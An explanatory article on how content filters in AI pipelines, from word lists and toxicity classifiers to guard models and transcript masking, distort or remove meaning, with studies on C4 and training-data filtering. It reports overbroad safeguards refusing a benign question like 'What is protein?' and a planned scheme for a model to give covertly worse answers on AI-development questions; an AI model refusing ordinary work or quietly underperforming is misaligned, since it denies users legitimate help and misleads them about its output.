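# Meaning lost to content moderation filters in AI pipelines

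## What a content filter does to text, and where it sits

A content filter is any automatic step that marks, alters, blocks or removes text because of its content. Social networks run filters on posts, transcription services run them on speech, and language model companies run them on training data, user prompts and model responses. These systems often form a pipeline, in which the output of one is the input of the next. If one filter removes a word, every later system and reader receives the text without it.

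The filters are meant to catch toxic, profane or unsafe text, but much other text uses the same words. People swear for emphasis. Clinical notes describe genitals and overdoses. Members of a targeted group may use a slur among themselves to express pride or familiarity (a reclaimed slur), and someone in a crisis may write plainly about wanting to die. Filtering such text can cause a loss of meaning, which is the difference between what a reader or system would have understood from the original and what it understands after filtering.

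### Why operators use filters

Online abuse suppresses marginalised voices and harms mental health, according to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). A 2017 German law required platforms to remove clearly illegal content, and platforms turned to automation because human moderators could not keep up with the volume. Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched Perspective API, a free service that scores text for toxicity, the same year. At its peak, it handled 500 million requests a day.

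Hiring more moderators is only a partial solution. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reports a simulation in which the best public classifiers, combined with the number of moderators platforms disclose, prevented only 24.5% of exposure to hateful tweets, averaged over six languages. Human reviewers also make mistakes. Meta says its newer AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans do and find 10% more violations, according to Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. Meta employees complain in the same article that the systems miss nuance and take down posts they should leave up. Both can be true, since the systems could make fewer mistakes overall and still misjudge the few posts that depend on nuance.

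The stakes are higher with the strongest language models. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* identifies large-scale cyberattacks and bioweapons as the dangers, calls the safeguards "intentionally broad" and acknowledges that they produce false positives. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered one in June 2026. But a provider has good reason to accept many false positives if a single missed request could contribute to a catastrophe.

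### How a filter reaches a decision

The oldest method is the word list, or blocklist, in which a filter reacts to listed words regardless of context. The crudest versions match strings of letters even inside longer words. In April 1996, AOL's profanity filter stopped residents of Scunthorpe, an English town, from opening accounts because of four letters in the town's name. This kind of substring error has been called the Scunthorpe problem ever since. Filters that replaced "ass" with "butt" made the same error when they turned "classic" into "clbuttic".

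Matching whole words, or keeping a list of exceptions, fixes most of this, but neither helps when a whole word has more than one sense. *Fietje* (2024), the paper on a Dutch language model, prints a list of words, any one of which was enough to remove a document from the training data. Its compilers knowingly included "zak", which can be an insult but is also the everyday word for a bag. The list also includes "pleuritis", which is both a Dutch curse and the medical name for an inflammation around the lungs. Lists also get reused for new purposes. According to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), the list used to filter C4, a large collection of web text for training language models, was first made to keep bad words out of a search engine's autocompletions.

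A toxicity classifier is a model that scores how abusive or offensive a text is. People label thousands of comments, and training adjusts the model until its scores fit the labels. The model then gives each new text a score, usually between 0 and 1, and the filter acts on texts that score above a threshold the operator picks. Perspective API, the best-known example, scores a text without considering the sender, the target or the conversation, as Hartmann and colleagues point out. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the API's last day of service.

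OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that such a classifier infers the rule it enforces from similarities among the examples that people labelled as bad, without being given the rule itself. If swear words are common in those examples, a swear word raises the score. Discourse, which makes forum software, gives the example of a post that uses an expletive in telling a friend how much the writer loves him. Perspective's standard model flags the post at the default threshold, but a variant for severe toxicity does not.

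The newest type of filter is the guard model, a language model that checks another model's prompts or answers against a list of harms. *Opir* (2026) traces the design to Llama Guard, an existing language model that its developers trained further on safety examples in six categories. Llama Guard reads a written policy together with the text and labels the text safe or unsafe. OpenAI's version also writes out its reasoning, and users can change its policy without retraining it. Qwen3Guard adds a middle label, "controversial".

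Applying a written policy with a reasoning model takes time and computing power, so in some domains OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers first and uses the reasoning model to review only the content they flag. OpenAI also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can outperform the reasoning model.

A language model does not necessarily judge words in context as a person would, either. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, 2026) used general-purpose language models to label news comments. Among comments that human raters had called non-toxic, Claude Haiku flagged as toxic 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those with four or more uses of it. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively. Showing the model the comment that each reply answered did not remove the bias.

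### Positions in the pipeline

A filter on training data removes text before the model is trained, so the model never learns from that text, and later users have no way to see that it is missing.

Filters on speech transcripts sit between the recording and everything that reads the text, and their defaults differ by provider. According to Google Cloud's *Enable the profanity filter*, masking is off until the customer turns it on, whereas according to Amazon Web Services' *Using custom vocabulary filters to delete, mask, or flag words*, the service masks racially sensitive terms automatically unless the customer asks support to stop.

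Other filters check prompts and answers later in the pipeline. Microsoft's *Configure content filters* describes a system that does both, grading text for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. An answer filter can run on the complete text or while the model is still writing. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a streaming version of Qwen3Guard that checks every token (a word or piece of a word) as the model produces it.

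Systems that look things up or use tools have more places where a filter can sit. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* lists retrieved documents and tool calls alongside prompts and answers. Anthropic's checks cover files, memory and web search results, so a user can trigger a check with text someone else wrote.

### One sentence, seven actions

The same flagged word can have very different consequences depending on what a filter does after detecting it. Suppose a patient leaves a voice message with a clinic: "I'm in so much fucking pain I can't breathe." A transcription service turns the message into text, and a language model sorts it by urgency. The swear word indicates how bad the pain is, though it adds no medical fact.

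| Action | What the next system receives | Can it tell that something is missing? |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the document | Nothing, neither the sentence nor the text around it | No |
| Delete the word | "I'm in so much pain I can't breathe" | No |
| Mask the word | "I'm in so much `***` pain I can't breathe" | Yes, but not which word |
| Block the request | An error message in place of an answer | Yes, if the program checks for it |
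| Send it to another model | The whole sentence | Nothing is missing, but a different model answers |
| Rewrite it | "I am in severe pain and have difficulty breathing" | No |
| Tag it | The whole sentence and a label | Nothing is missing |

Content filters usually drop flagged text from training data. When a filter works on whole web pages, one swear word in a reader's comment can remove the entire page.

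Deleting a word sometimes leaves a visible gap. In an example from Amazon Web Services, the filtered sentence contains the words "a list of or words". The patient's message shows no gap, because a sentence is nearly always grammatical without a swear word used for emphasis. Deletion is therefore hardest to notice when the deleted word was there for emphasis.

Masking replaces a word with asterisks or another placeholder and leaves the rest of the text in place. Google Cloud keeps the first letter, which is often enough for a reader to guess the word. Amazon Web Services replaces any listed word with three asterisks and suggests using the same feature to hide the name of an unreleased product, so a reader can't tell from the mask whether the speaker swore. Masks can also be hard to find afterwards. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026), a study of chat on an online game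 platform, needed scoring rules to locate them and excluded masks of length one or two as too ambiguous.

Blocking is easy for software to detect. On the service that Microsoft documents, a blocked prompt returns an error code, and a filtered answer includes a marker showing that the content filter ended it. An answer already streaming to the user stops partway. Depending on the clinic's program, the patient may see an explanation or a blank screen. When Microsoft's filter is down, text goes through unfiltered, and the only sign is an error note in the response.

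Sending the request to another model keeps the words intact. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Anthropic's consumer apps show a notice and label the answer with the model that wrote it. OpenAI announced in 2025 that it would route conversations with signs of acute distress, which might well include the patient's, to a reasoning model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reprinted by Willison that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked, so a user who doesn't ask may never know the model changed. Anthropic at first planned to give worse answers, without telling users, when they asked Fable 5 about developing advanced language models. After an outcry that Understanding AI describes, it switched within days to downgrading those requests openly.

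A rewriting filter produces fluent text that doesn't show it was changed. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Process* allows an input filter to rephrase the user's text before it reaches the model. The rewrite in the table turns "can't breathe" into "difficulty breathing", which is milder and treats a possible figure of speech as a symptom. The downstream model cannot undo either change. Simple word lists can also rewrite text. In 2008, a news site that automatically replaced "gay" with "homosexual" changed the sprinter Tyson Gay's name to "Tyson Homosexual".

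Tagging loses nothing as long as a later step reads the tag. Microsoft's tags, which it calls annotations, give the category, the severity and whether the filter blocked the text. For agents (models that carry out tasks with tools), Microsoft offers tags only together with blocking.

### Counting a filter's errors

A false positive is a text the filter flags although it does not break the rule the filter is meant to enforce. A false negative breaks the rule and passes. Take an invented filter that reads 1,000 messages, 100 of which break the rule:

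| | Breaks the rule | Does not break it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 40 (false positives) | 120 |
| Passed | 20 (false negatives) | 860 | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The flag rate, the share of texts the filter marks, is 12%. Precision is the share of flagged texts that break the rule, here 80 of 120, or 67%. Recall is the share of rule-breaking texts the filter catches, here 80 of 100, or 80%.

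Precision depends heavily on how common violations are. If the same filter, with the same error rates, screens 1,000 messages of which only 10 break the rule, it catches 8 and wrongly flags about 44, so its precision falls to roughly 15%. Filters tested on a balanced set of good and bad texts therefore tend to be less precise on real traffic, where most messages follow the rules.

Lowering a filter's threshold catches more violations but also flags more innocent text. For research with Perspective, *Digital Guardians* (2025) cites a recommended range of 0.7 to 0.9, which is wide enough to change results considerably. The labels on such settings can also be misleading. In Microsoft's newer guardrail documentation, "low" flags everything of low severity and above, which makes it the strictest setting, yet the same table calls it the least restrictive. Microsoft's own example of low-severity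 self-harm text is a grieving person asking for advice, and an operator who trusts the label could block that message.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two judges, such as a filter and a human rater, beyond what they would reach by chance. In the first table, they agree on 940 of 1,000 messages, a rate of 0.94. Two judges flagging 12% and 10% of messages at random would agree at a rate of 0.804 (0.12 × 0.10 + 0.88 × 0.90). Kappa is the gain over chance divided by the largest possible gain, which here is (0.94 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804), or about 0.69. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

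Kappa does not show where the errors fall. It would be 0.69 whether the 40 false positives were scattered over all senders or all came from patients in pain. In a real case, Yue found that one Claude setting agreed with human raters better than Google's Gemma did (0.31 against 0.26), yet its labels showed toxicity rising deeper into reply threads, while the raters' labels and Gemma's showed it falling.

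### When a correct flag loses meaning

All these figures measure whether the filter was right to flag text, and none measures how the filter's action then changes that text. If the clinic's rule is "no profanity in transcripts", flagging the patient's swear word is correct and counts towards the filter's precision. But deleting the word means the transcript sent to the sorting model makes the patient sound calmer than they were on the call.

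Amazon's default masking of racially sensitive terms raises the same difficulty. Suppose an employee records a complaint and repeats the slur that a colleague used. The filter correctly identifies the word as a slur, but an investigator who has only the transcript cannot tell which slur it was, and that may be the central fact of the case.

A filter can also produce a false positive without losing any meaning, as when it tags an address in Scunthorpe as obscene but nothing downstream acts on the tag. The harm from a flag depends on the action taken and on how the text is used next. Masking a slur in call transcripts doesn't matter if a company uses them only to count calls by topic, but it matters a great deal if the company searches them for harassment.

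## Filtering training data: which texts a model never learns from

Developers train a language model to predict the next token in billions of web pages, so it learns how people use a word only from the pages the filters kept. Changing the model's settings later can't restore what it would have learned from a removed page without further training.

### The word list behind C4

Google researchers built C4 from an April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. One of their filters dropped every document that contained any word on the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", which was first made for search autocompletions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* recreated C4 without that filter and compared the two versions.

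The list removed about 30 million of 395 million documents (8%), which contained 21% of the tokens. The removed documents were therefore more than three times as long, on average, as those that stayed. A longer page is more likely to contain a listed word.

To see what these documents were about, the team used software to sort a random sample of 100,000 into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, holding 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others covered medicine, law, politics, religion, gaming and infant care, and some corresponded to hate speech.

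The team also checked 22 patterns for identity terms to see which ones the list hit hardest. Their measure, pointwise mutual information (PMI), compares how often two things occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI = log2 [ P(term and removed) / (P(term) × P(removed)) ]

A term's pointwise mutual information (PMI) with removal is the base-2 logarithm of the removal rate among documents containing the term divided by the removal rate among all documents. If a filter removes 10% of all documents but 30% of those with a given term, the PMI is log2(0.30 / 0.10) = log2(3), or about 1.6. A PMI of 0 means that documents with the term are removed at the same rate as documents overall, and each additional point doubles the rate. Words for sexual orientation, including "heterosexual", scored highest, well above words for race and ethnicity.

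A high PMI does not show that the removals were wrong. Pornographic sites use "lesbian" as a category label, for instance, so a filter aimed at pornography will often remove documents containing the word even when it works as intended. The team therefore read a random sample of excluded documents, apparently 50 for each word, and found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were harmless. Several of these were about same-sex marriage or dating. Because the samples were small, the true shares could be about 13% to 35% for "lesbian" and 24% to 50% for "gay".

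So most of these removals were correct. Neither figure measures the share of all harmless pages about gay people that the list removed, because calculating that share would also require checking the pages it kept.

The list removed an estimated 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, against 6.2% in White-aligned English. The team used an existing statistical model to estimate each document's dialect. These estimates are rough because the model learned its dialects from tweets matched to US census data, and it may classify informal writing full of swear words as African American English, whoever wrote it. African American English makes up 0.07% of C4 after the filtering. Given the 42% cut, it would have made up only around 0.11% without the list.

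The team recommended against using word lists on web data at all.

### How the gaps reach the model

Filtering C4 affected T5, a model trained on it, before training began. Google built T5's vocabulary from the filtered text. The vocabulary has no entry for "sex", so T5 has to read the word as "s" followed by "ex".

It is harder to tell whether a model gets worse at handling people's language, and two studies from 2021 approached this question in different ways. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) started with a finished model, OpenAI's GPT-2, and used four methods to make it less toxic. One trained the model further on non-toxic comments, two steered its choice of words, and one had it write ten continuations and kept the least toxic. All four relied on the same set of labelled online comments to define what counts as toxic.

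The team then measured perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 50 is equivalent to choosing among 50 equally likely tokens at each step. One of the steering methods multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English, and by 4.3 on harmless tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Untreated GPT-2 already had about three times as high a perplexity on African American English as on White-aligned versions of the same tweets. The other method, whose strength the team could adjust, raised that ratio to nearly 400 at its strongest setting, although nobody would deploy a model in that state.

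Xu and colleagues trace the damage to the labelled comments. Crowdworkers who don't know African American English often mistake it for abuse and label it "toxic". Because a lot of real abuse targets minorities, words for minorities also appear disproportionately in the toxic examples. A classifier trained on such data learns to treat the words themselves as signs of toxicity, and the language model learns to avoid them. Some of the rise in perplexity occurs because the team tuned the methods on comments and tested them on tweets. None of the four methods filters the original training data.

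Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) tested that directly in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*. They trained the same 1.4-billion-parameter model on four versions of C4. One was the standard C4, already screened by the word list. From the other three, they had also removed every document that Perspective API scored above a threshold. They then had each model continue each prompt 25 times and counted how often at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic by Perspective's score.

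| Threshold for dropping a document | Documents left | Toxic at least once, toxic prompts | Toxic at least once, other prompts | Loss on C4 text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra filter | 100% | 87% | 44% | 2.37 |
| 0.2 | 85% | 63% | 28% | 2.42 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 56% | 20% | 2.48 |
| 0.05 | 22% | 41% | 17% | 2.66 |

Filtering made the models much safer, and human raters confirmed that the filtered models wrote less toxic text. The last column shows how filtering affected loss, the prediction error that training tries to reduce (perplexity is the same quantity on an exponential scale). Under the strictest filter, loss rose to about the level of an unfiltered model a third the size. These thresholds are far stricter than the 0.7 to 0.9 recommended for research with Perspective, so a moderate filter would raise loss less and presumably also reduce toxicity less.

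Some of the extra loss is intended. Filtering raised loss by 34% on the most toxic documents and by 7% on the least toxic, and a model that is bad at predicting abuse is less likely to write it. But filtering also raised loss unevenly on harmless text. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors almost equally well (losses of 3.412 and 3.414), and after filtering, loss was higher on the sentences about women. Of the ethnic groups compared, the unfiltered model did best on sentences about Hispanic Americans, and filtering raised loss most on those sentences. Loss also rose more on tweets in African American English than on tweets in White-aligned English.

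The same groups also benefited from filtering. When the prompts were tweets in African American English, human raters' average toxicity score for the continuations fell from 0.11 to 0.02 under the strictest filter. For prompts in White-aligned English, it fell from 0.10 to 0.04. The samples were small (100 per dialect and model), but there is no sign in them that filtering reduced toxicity less for African American English.

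The study also found a problem with using the same toxicity classifier to filter text and to evaluate the results. Of the most strictly filtered model's continuations that Perspective still scored above 0.5, 30% contained the word "gay". Human raters considered most of the highest-scoring continuations from strongly detoxified models harmless. Past a certain point, more filtering therefore mainly removes text that the classifier wrongly scores as toxic.

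### Filtering by web address

These results influenced how later teams built their data. In *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023) describe a collection of five trillion tokens from which they filtered adult content by web address alone. They say they avoided filtering on page text because classifiers over-filter text from minorities, as Welbl and colleagues had found, and word lists over-filter legal and medical pages, as the C4 study had found.

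Their filter combines a list of 4.6 million blocked sites with a check of the words in a page's web address. Some strings, such as "groupsex", block a page wherever they occur in the address, even inside a longer word. The team kept "ass" out of this group because it would block addresses containing "massachusetts". Words such as "porn" block a page only when they stand alone. Milder words such as "sex", "webcam" and "escort" block a page only if at least two of them occur, so a legal or medical page with one such word in its address gets through.

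A filter that blocks pages by web address makes fewer kinds of mistakes, but each one can remove an entire site. When the team tested the blocklist on 832 million pages, it matched 0.73% of them. The team then checked every site with more than 4,000 matches, which included blogging platforms and pop-culture news sites. Fewer than 100 sites were on the list by mistake, but they accounted for a significant share of the blocked pages.

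The approach also leaves most abuse in place. About 4.5 million of the listed sites are categorized as adult content, and 390 as hate and racism. An abusive comment under an ordinary news article passes the filter. Perspective rated RefinedWeb about as toxic as The Pile, a widely used collection assembled partly from books and academic papers. The team accepted this to keep more harmless text.

### Seven filters on the same pages

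According to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), most developers still remove only a small amount of harmful text, which they identify by web address or explicit profanity. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) mentions automated filtering of "not safe for work" content across a new language model's training data.

Outsiders can rarely inspect such filters. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports and found that developers now tend not to disclose the details. The two researchers therefore rebuilt seven filters from published descriptions and ran them on five samples of about 100,000 English web pages each, all from August 2024. They counted the mentions of named people that each filter removed, and took the people's gender and origin from Wikidata, an open database.

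The C4 word list, applied here to sentences instead of whole pages, removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. In the group the study calls post-colonial, which includes African Americans, it removed 3.0% of the mentions of women and 1.6% of those of men. Three toxicity classifiers removed less than 1% of the mentions in every group. Two of them removed roughly two to four times as large a share of women's mentions as of men's. The third, Perspective at a threshold of 0.8, removed nearly the same share from every group, between 0.11% and 0.13%.

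In the study's breakdown of removed mentions by occupation, "pornographic actor" was the occupation removed most often among Western women, though it is not among their five most common occupations in the samples. Part of the gap between women and men therefore comes from the list removing sexual content, as its users intended. Stranisci and Hardmeier acknowledge that such removals are not necessarily bad, but point out that they still make particular groups of women rarer in the data.

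The most frequent matches show how crude the lists are. The C4 list most often matched "dick", "sex", "porn", "ass" and "nude". Every sentence in this test mentions a named person, so some matches for "dick" may be men called Dick. A second list, derived from the hate speech database Hatebase, most often matched "slave", "married to", "blacks", "dykes" and "of white", so it would flag a history of the slave trade or a wedding announcement.

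Filters with the same purpose also remove different texts. A classifier called profanity-check flagged only 36% of the sentences flagged by a toxicity classifier used in making the open Dolma dataset. A developer's choice between the two therefore changes which texts are missing from the data.

The remaining two of the seven were quality filters, which keep pages that resemble a trusted source. One had learned from Wikipedia and the other from OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. They removed 15% and 45% of sentences, far more than any toxicity filter. Yet of the sentences that the word lists or toxicity classifiers had marked as harmful, 90.5% and 69.3% were still there afterwards. (For the Wikipedia filter, the paper's text gives 93.5% and its table 90.5%.)

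If the two filters had deleted sentences at random, 85% and 55% of those marked as harmful would have remained. The marked sentences were more likely to survive than the average sentence, so relying on a quality filter to remove abuse as a side effect gives less protection than random deletion. Some of the marked sentences were surely false positives, but that is unlikely to mean that the filters removed well-written abuse.

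### The 2026 audit of filters and guard models

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, June 2026) extended this work to guard models. The audit compares four training-data filters with three guard models on sentences from Common Crawl. The table shows the percentage of sentences flagged, grouped by who is mentioned.

| | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Men | Women |
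|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 |
| Hatebase word list | 5.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Dolma classifier | 23.0 | 20.5 | 23.5 | 25.5 |
| HateBERT classifier | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Llama Guard | 21.5 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 30.1 |
| MD-Judge | 33.0 | 48.1 | 31.3 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6 | 68.3 | 42.1 | 56.5 |

The C4 list and all three guard models flag mentions of transgender people 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as mentions of cisgender people, and mentions of women more often than mentions of men. Hatebase shows a small difference in the opposite direction, and the other two filters show little difference. Qwen3Guard's rates are high partly because the audit counts its middle label, "controversial", as a flag.

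The paper's rates come from 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged, so they don't mean that the C4 list removes three quarters of everything written about transgender people. In the unselected samples of the earlier benchmark, the same list removed at most 4.2% of any group's mentions.

Selecting sentences in this way can even reverse a comparison. Suppose a list flags 15 of 1,000 sentences about group A and 20 of 1,000 about group B, so B fares worse. If all the filters together flag 20 sentences about A and 40 about B, the list accounts for 75% of the flagged sentences about A but only 50% of those about B, and A now appears to fare worse. The gap between women and men is better supported than the gap between transgender and cisgender people because it also appears in the earlier benchmark, where nobody had preselected the sentences.

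The paper's numbers are also inconsistent. If every sentence had a flag from at least one of the four filters, their rates for any group would add up to at least 100%. For cisgender people they add up to 77%, so either the calculation included some unflagged sentences or the description of the set is wrong. The two subsets also add up to 329,869 sentences, but the paper gives their combined total as 308,308. The direction of the differences may well be right, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

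The most extreme result concerns sentences that mention Central America or its people. The C4 list flagged 99.3% of them, Qwen3Guard 98.7% and Llama Guard 95.9%, while Hatebase flagged 0.2% and the Dolma classifier 8.1%. The paper doesn't give the number of sentences, but a rate of 0.2% requires at least 400 or so. If these were near-copies of the same advertisement, they would produce this pattern, because nearly every sentence would contain the same sexual term and hardly any would contain a slur. The confidence intervals assume the sentences are independent, so they would not reveal this repetition. Until someone looks at the sentences, these rates are weak evidence of bias against Central Americans.

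Two linguistics students also judged 500 sentences for the audit. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guard models flagged. One sentence they wanted to keep described how doctors examine a wart. The Dolma classifier had flagged it, and Qwen3Guard had labeled it controversial under "Unethical Acts".

Those two percentages probably overstate the error rate on ordinary flagged text. The researchers deliberately chose more sentences on which filters and guard models disagreed, and in each such case one of the two must differ from the human verdict. The students agreed with each other on 85% of sentences, with a kappa of 0.46. Comments on advertisements for sex work were divided. For 41 sentences, the comment was that they turn sex workers into a commodity and should be removed, and for 22, that removing them would make sex workers invisible. A different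 pair of judges could shift the totals noticeably, though probably not enough for most of the flags to be judged justified.

Training-data filters and guard models overlap in what they flag. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard each agree with the C4 word list at a kappa of about 0.50, which is closer than either comes to Llama Guard. This suggests that when filtering thins out a topic in the training data, a guard model will often block that topic again later. It doesn't prove that the guard models and the word list react to the same words, since sexual text tends to contain sexual vocabulary.

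Of 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged, the guard models also classified between 3,921 and 10,800 as unsafe. Most of those flagged by Llama Guard concerned intellectual property or privacy, which none of the four filters is designed to detect. But MD-Judge put 2,948 sentences in its category for toxicity and harmful representation, which three of the four filters are designed to detect. If those labels are correct, word lists and older classifiers miss a good deal of abuse while removing harmless pages.

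### Where filtering works best

The strongest argument for filtering training data is that nobody can switch the filtering off after training. Filters on prompts and answers work only while the developer controls access to the model. Once the weights are public, anyone can run the model without those filters or retrain it to undo its safety training, but neither step recovers dangerous text the model never read.

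Filtering training data works for dangerous knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that removing text related to biological threats produced models that lacked the knowledge and resisted attempts to train it back in. The evidence is less favourable for toxicity. The same paper discusses two earlier experiments in which models trained on data without toxic text, and then given safety training, were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained on unfiltered data.

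The researchers suspect that the difference depends on how much specific knowledge a harmful output requires. A model cannot explain how to make a pathogen without precise facts, which a filter can remove. But insulting someone takes no special knowledge, and a model trained without examples of abuse may be worse at recognising it. Welbl and colleagues found a hint of this when a toxicity classifier built on their most strictly filtered model performed slightly worse than one built on the unfiltered model, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.73 against 0.78.

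Their experiments also tested leaving the training data alone and screening the model's output instead. With up to four attempts per prompt, this cut the chance of a toxic continuation after a toxic prompt from 87% to 31%. The strictest training filter lowered it only to 41%, and did so by discarding 78% of the documents. Using both lowered it to 8%. A company that runs its own model can therefore get most of the benefit without removing anything from the training data, but one that plans to release the weights cannot rely on an output filter.

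A strict filter on pages about weaponising pathogens is much easier to defend than an equally strict one on pages with swear words. The harm from pathogen pages is greater, filtering is more effective against it, and fewer harmless texts are likely to depend on the material removed.

### Removing tokens instead of documents

Much of the damage so far comes from dropping a whole page over a single word or passage. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested filtering individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to keep it out of a model while leaving biology in.

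A small classifier first labels each token in the training text as medical or not, using the words on both sides because "virus" can also be a term from computer security. The developer can then use loss masking or removal. With loss masking, the model still processes the medical tokens as context, but training ignores its errors in predicting them. Removal also ignores these errors, but replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never receives the original. Either way, the rest of the page stays in the training data.

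Rathi and Radford trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters on text filtered in these ways. The largest model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computing power. For document filtering, the fraction was about one 30th. In a separate comparison with smaller models, they varied how much text each method removed and found that token filtering always harmed biology knowledge less for the same loss of medical knowledge. The filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions and about as well as unfiltered models on subjects outside biology and medicine.

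Token removal even made it easier to teach the model when to refuse. Once taught to decline medical questions, the model trained on token-filtered data declined them twice as often as the one trained on unfiltered data, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. The model trained on document-filtered data refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

Even in the method's own test, small increases in the classifier's error rate made the filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by lowering the threshold, but the model then gets worse at everything. The filtered models also had trouble distinguishing between branches of medicine, such as neurology and infectious disease, so a developer could not easily allow one and block the other.

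Rathi and Radford tested the method only on medical knowledge, so whether it would help with toxic language is unknown. They expect toxicity to be harder to filter because the words in an insult also appear in harmless sentences. For C4, a token filter would at least have kept the rest of each page about same-sex marriage or infant care. Loss masking might also suit swear words and slurs, because the model could process them in context without being trained to produce them. The classifier would still have to distinguish an insult from a friendly use of the same word, and if it were trained on the comments that misled GPT-2's detoxifiers, it would mask the wrong tokens.

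## Masking swear words in transcripts and captions

Filters on speech transcripts usually act on single words and leave the rest of the sentence unchanged. How much meaning is lost depends on why the speaker used the word.

### What swear words convey

For *Why Swear?* (2018), Holgate, Cachola and colleagues collected 8,524 swear words from 7,800 tweets and had seven people label the function of each. The examples below, from the paper, show one word in all six functions. The percentages cover every swear word in the set.

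| Function | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasis | 29.8% | "today is a good ass day" |
| Emotion | 24.8% | "a pain in the ass" |
| Manner of speaking | 17.0% | "save my ass" |
| Aggression | 15.2% | "You are an ass" |
| No vulgar meaning | 8.2% | "Kick Ass 2", a film title |
| Group identity | 4.7% | "a group of ass kickers" |

Only about 15% of the swear words were used to attack someone, while more than half were used to add emphasis or express emotion. Emphasis and emotion are hard to tell apart. When the final label was one of the two, nearly a fifth of the individual labels were the other.

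The team left out swearing in response to physical pain because people do it aloud but hardly ever in tweets, so transcripts of speech will contain some of it. Swearing can also signal familiarity. Eric Bailey, who writes about accessibility, finds that light swearing among colleagues can build camaraderie.

The choice of word is a strong clue to its function. In the tweets, "fucking" added emphasis 85% of the time, and "asshole" was aggressive 86% of the time. Masking the word removes this clue. Some words also need context, since "fuck" expressed emotion in 40% of cases, aggression in 29% and emphasis in 22%. Holgate and colleagues raised a hate speech detector's F1 score by 3.7 points by giving it information about the function of each swear word.

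### How deletion changes the tone

Much the same team also measured how removing swear words changes a reader's impression. In *Expressively vulgar*, Cachola, Holgate and colleagues (2018) had nine people rate each tweet from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive) and obtained usable ratings for 6,791 tweets. They then deleted the swear words and collected new ratings. About 5% of the tweets became unintelligible to most raters.

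Of the tweets first rated negative, 40% now seemed milder, 6% harsher and 7% positive. Of those first rated positive, 34% now seemed less positive, 15% more positive and 4% negative. On average across each whole group, the negative tweets became about 0.47 points less negative and the positive ones about 0.24 points less positive.

Some of this movement is noise, because extreme scores tend to drift towards the average when a measurement is repeated. The paper reports no second rating of the unaltered tweets, which would have shown the size of this drift. But drift alone should have moved the positive tweets more than the negative ones, because they were further from the set's average of about 2.5. The negative tweets instead moved twice as far, so deleting swear words does seem to make complaints sound milder.

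The study's test of sentiment models is much weaker evidence, although its main results appear to show that masking makes the models less accurate. A model that read the tweets as written had an average error of 0.791 points. Replacing every swear word with the same placeholder raised the error to 0.898, while keeping the word and adding a marker after it lowered the error to 0.761.

The errors for each type of tweet show that these models had learned very little. The model with the added marker was off by almost exactly 3 points on very positive tweets, 2 on positive, 1 on neutral, 0 on negative and 1 on very negative. A model that always predicted "somewhat negative" would make the same errors. The masked model's errors match those of a model that always predicted "neutral". A second test, on 339 tweets from another collection, also found a lower error without masking (1.32) than with it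 (1.67), but the paper gives no breakdown that would rule out the same problem.

*Uncovering the Limits of Text-based Emotion Detection* (2021) describes an emotion detector whose developers kept foul language in the training data because they expected it to be a strong emotional signal. An unmasked transcript may not help a detector much if its training data contained no swear words.

### What speech services do by default

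Whether the transcript of a call masks swear words depends on the provider. Microsoft masks them in its Azure Speech service unless the customer chooses another setting. YouTube's *Use automatic captioning* describes a similar default for automatic captions. DeepL masks profanity in DeepL Voice, its product for transcribing and translating meetings, and nobody can turn that off.

Other companies let customers decide. The filter described in Deepgram's *Profanity filtering* is off by default, as is the one in AssemblyAI's streaming service. Speechmatics' *Formatting* describes a tag that marks profanity in English, Italian and Spanish so that customers can choose whether to censor it.

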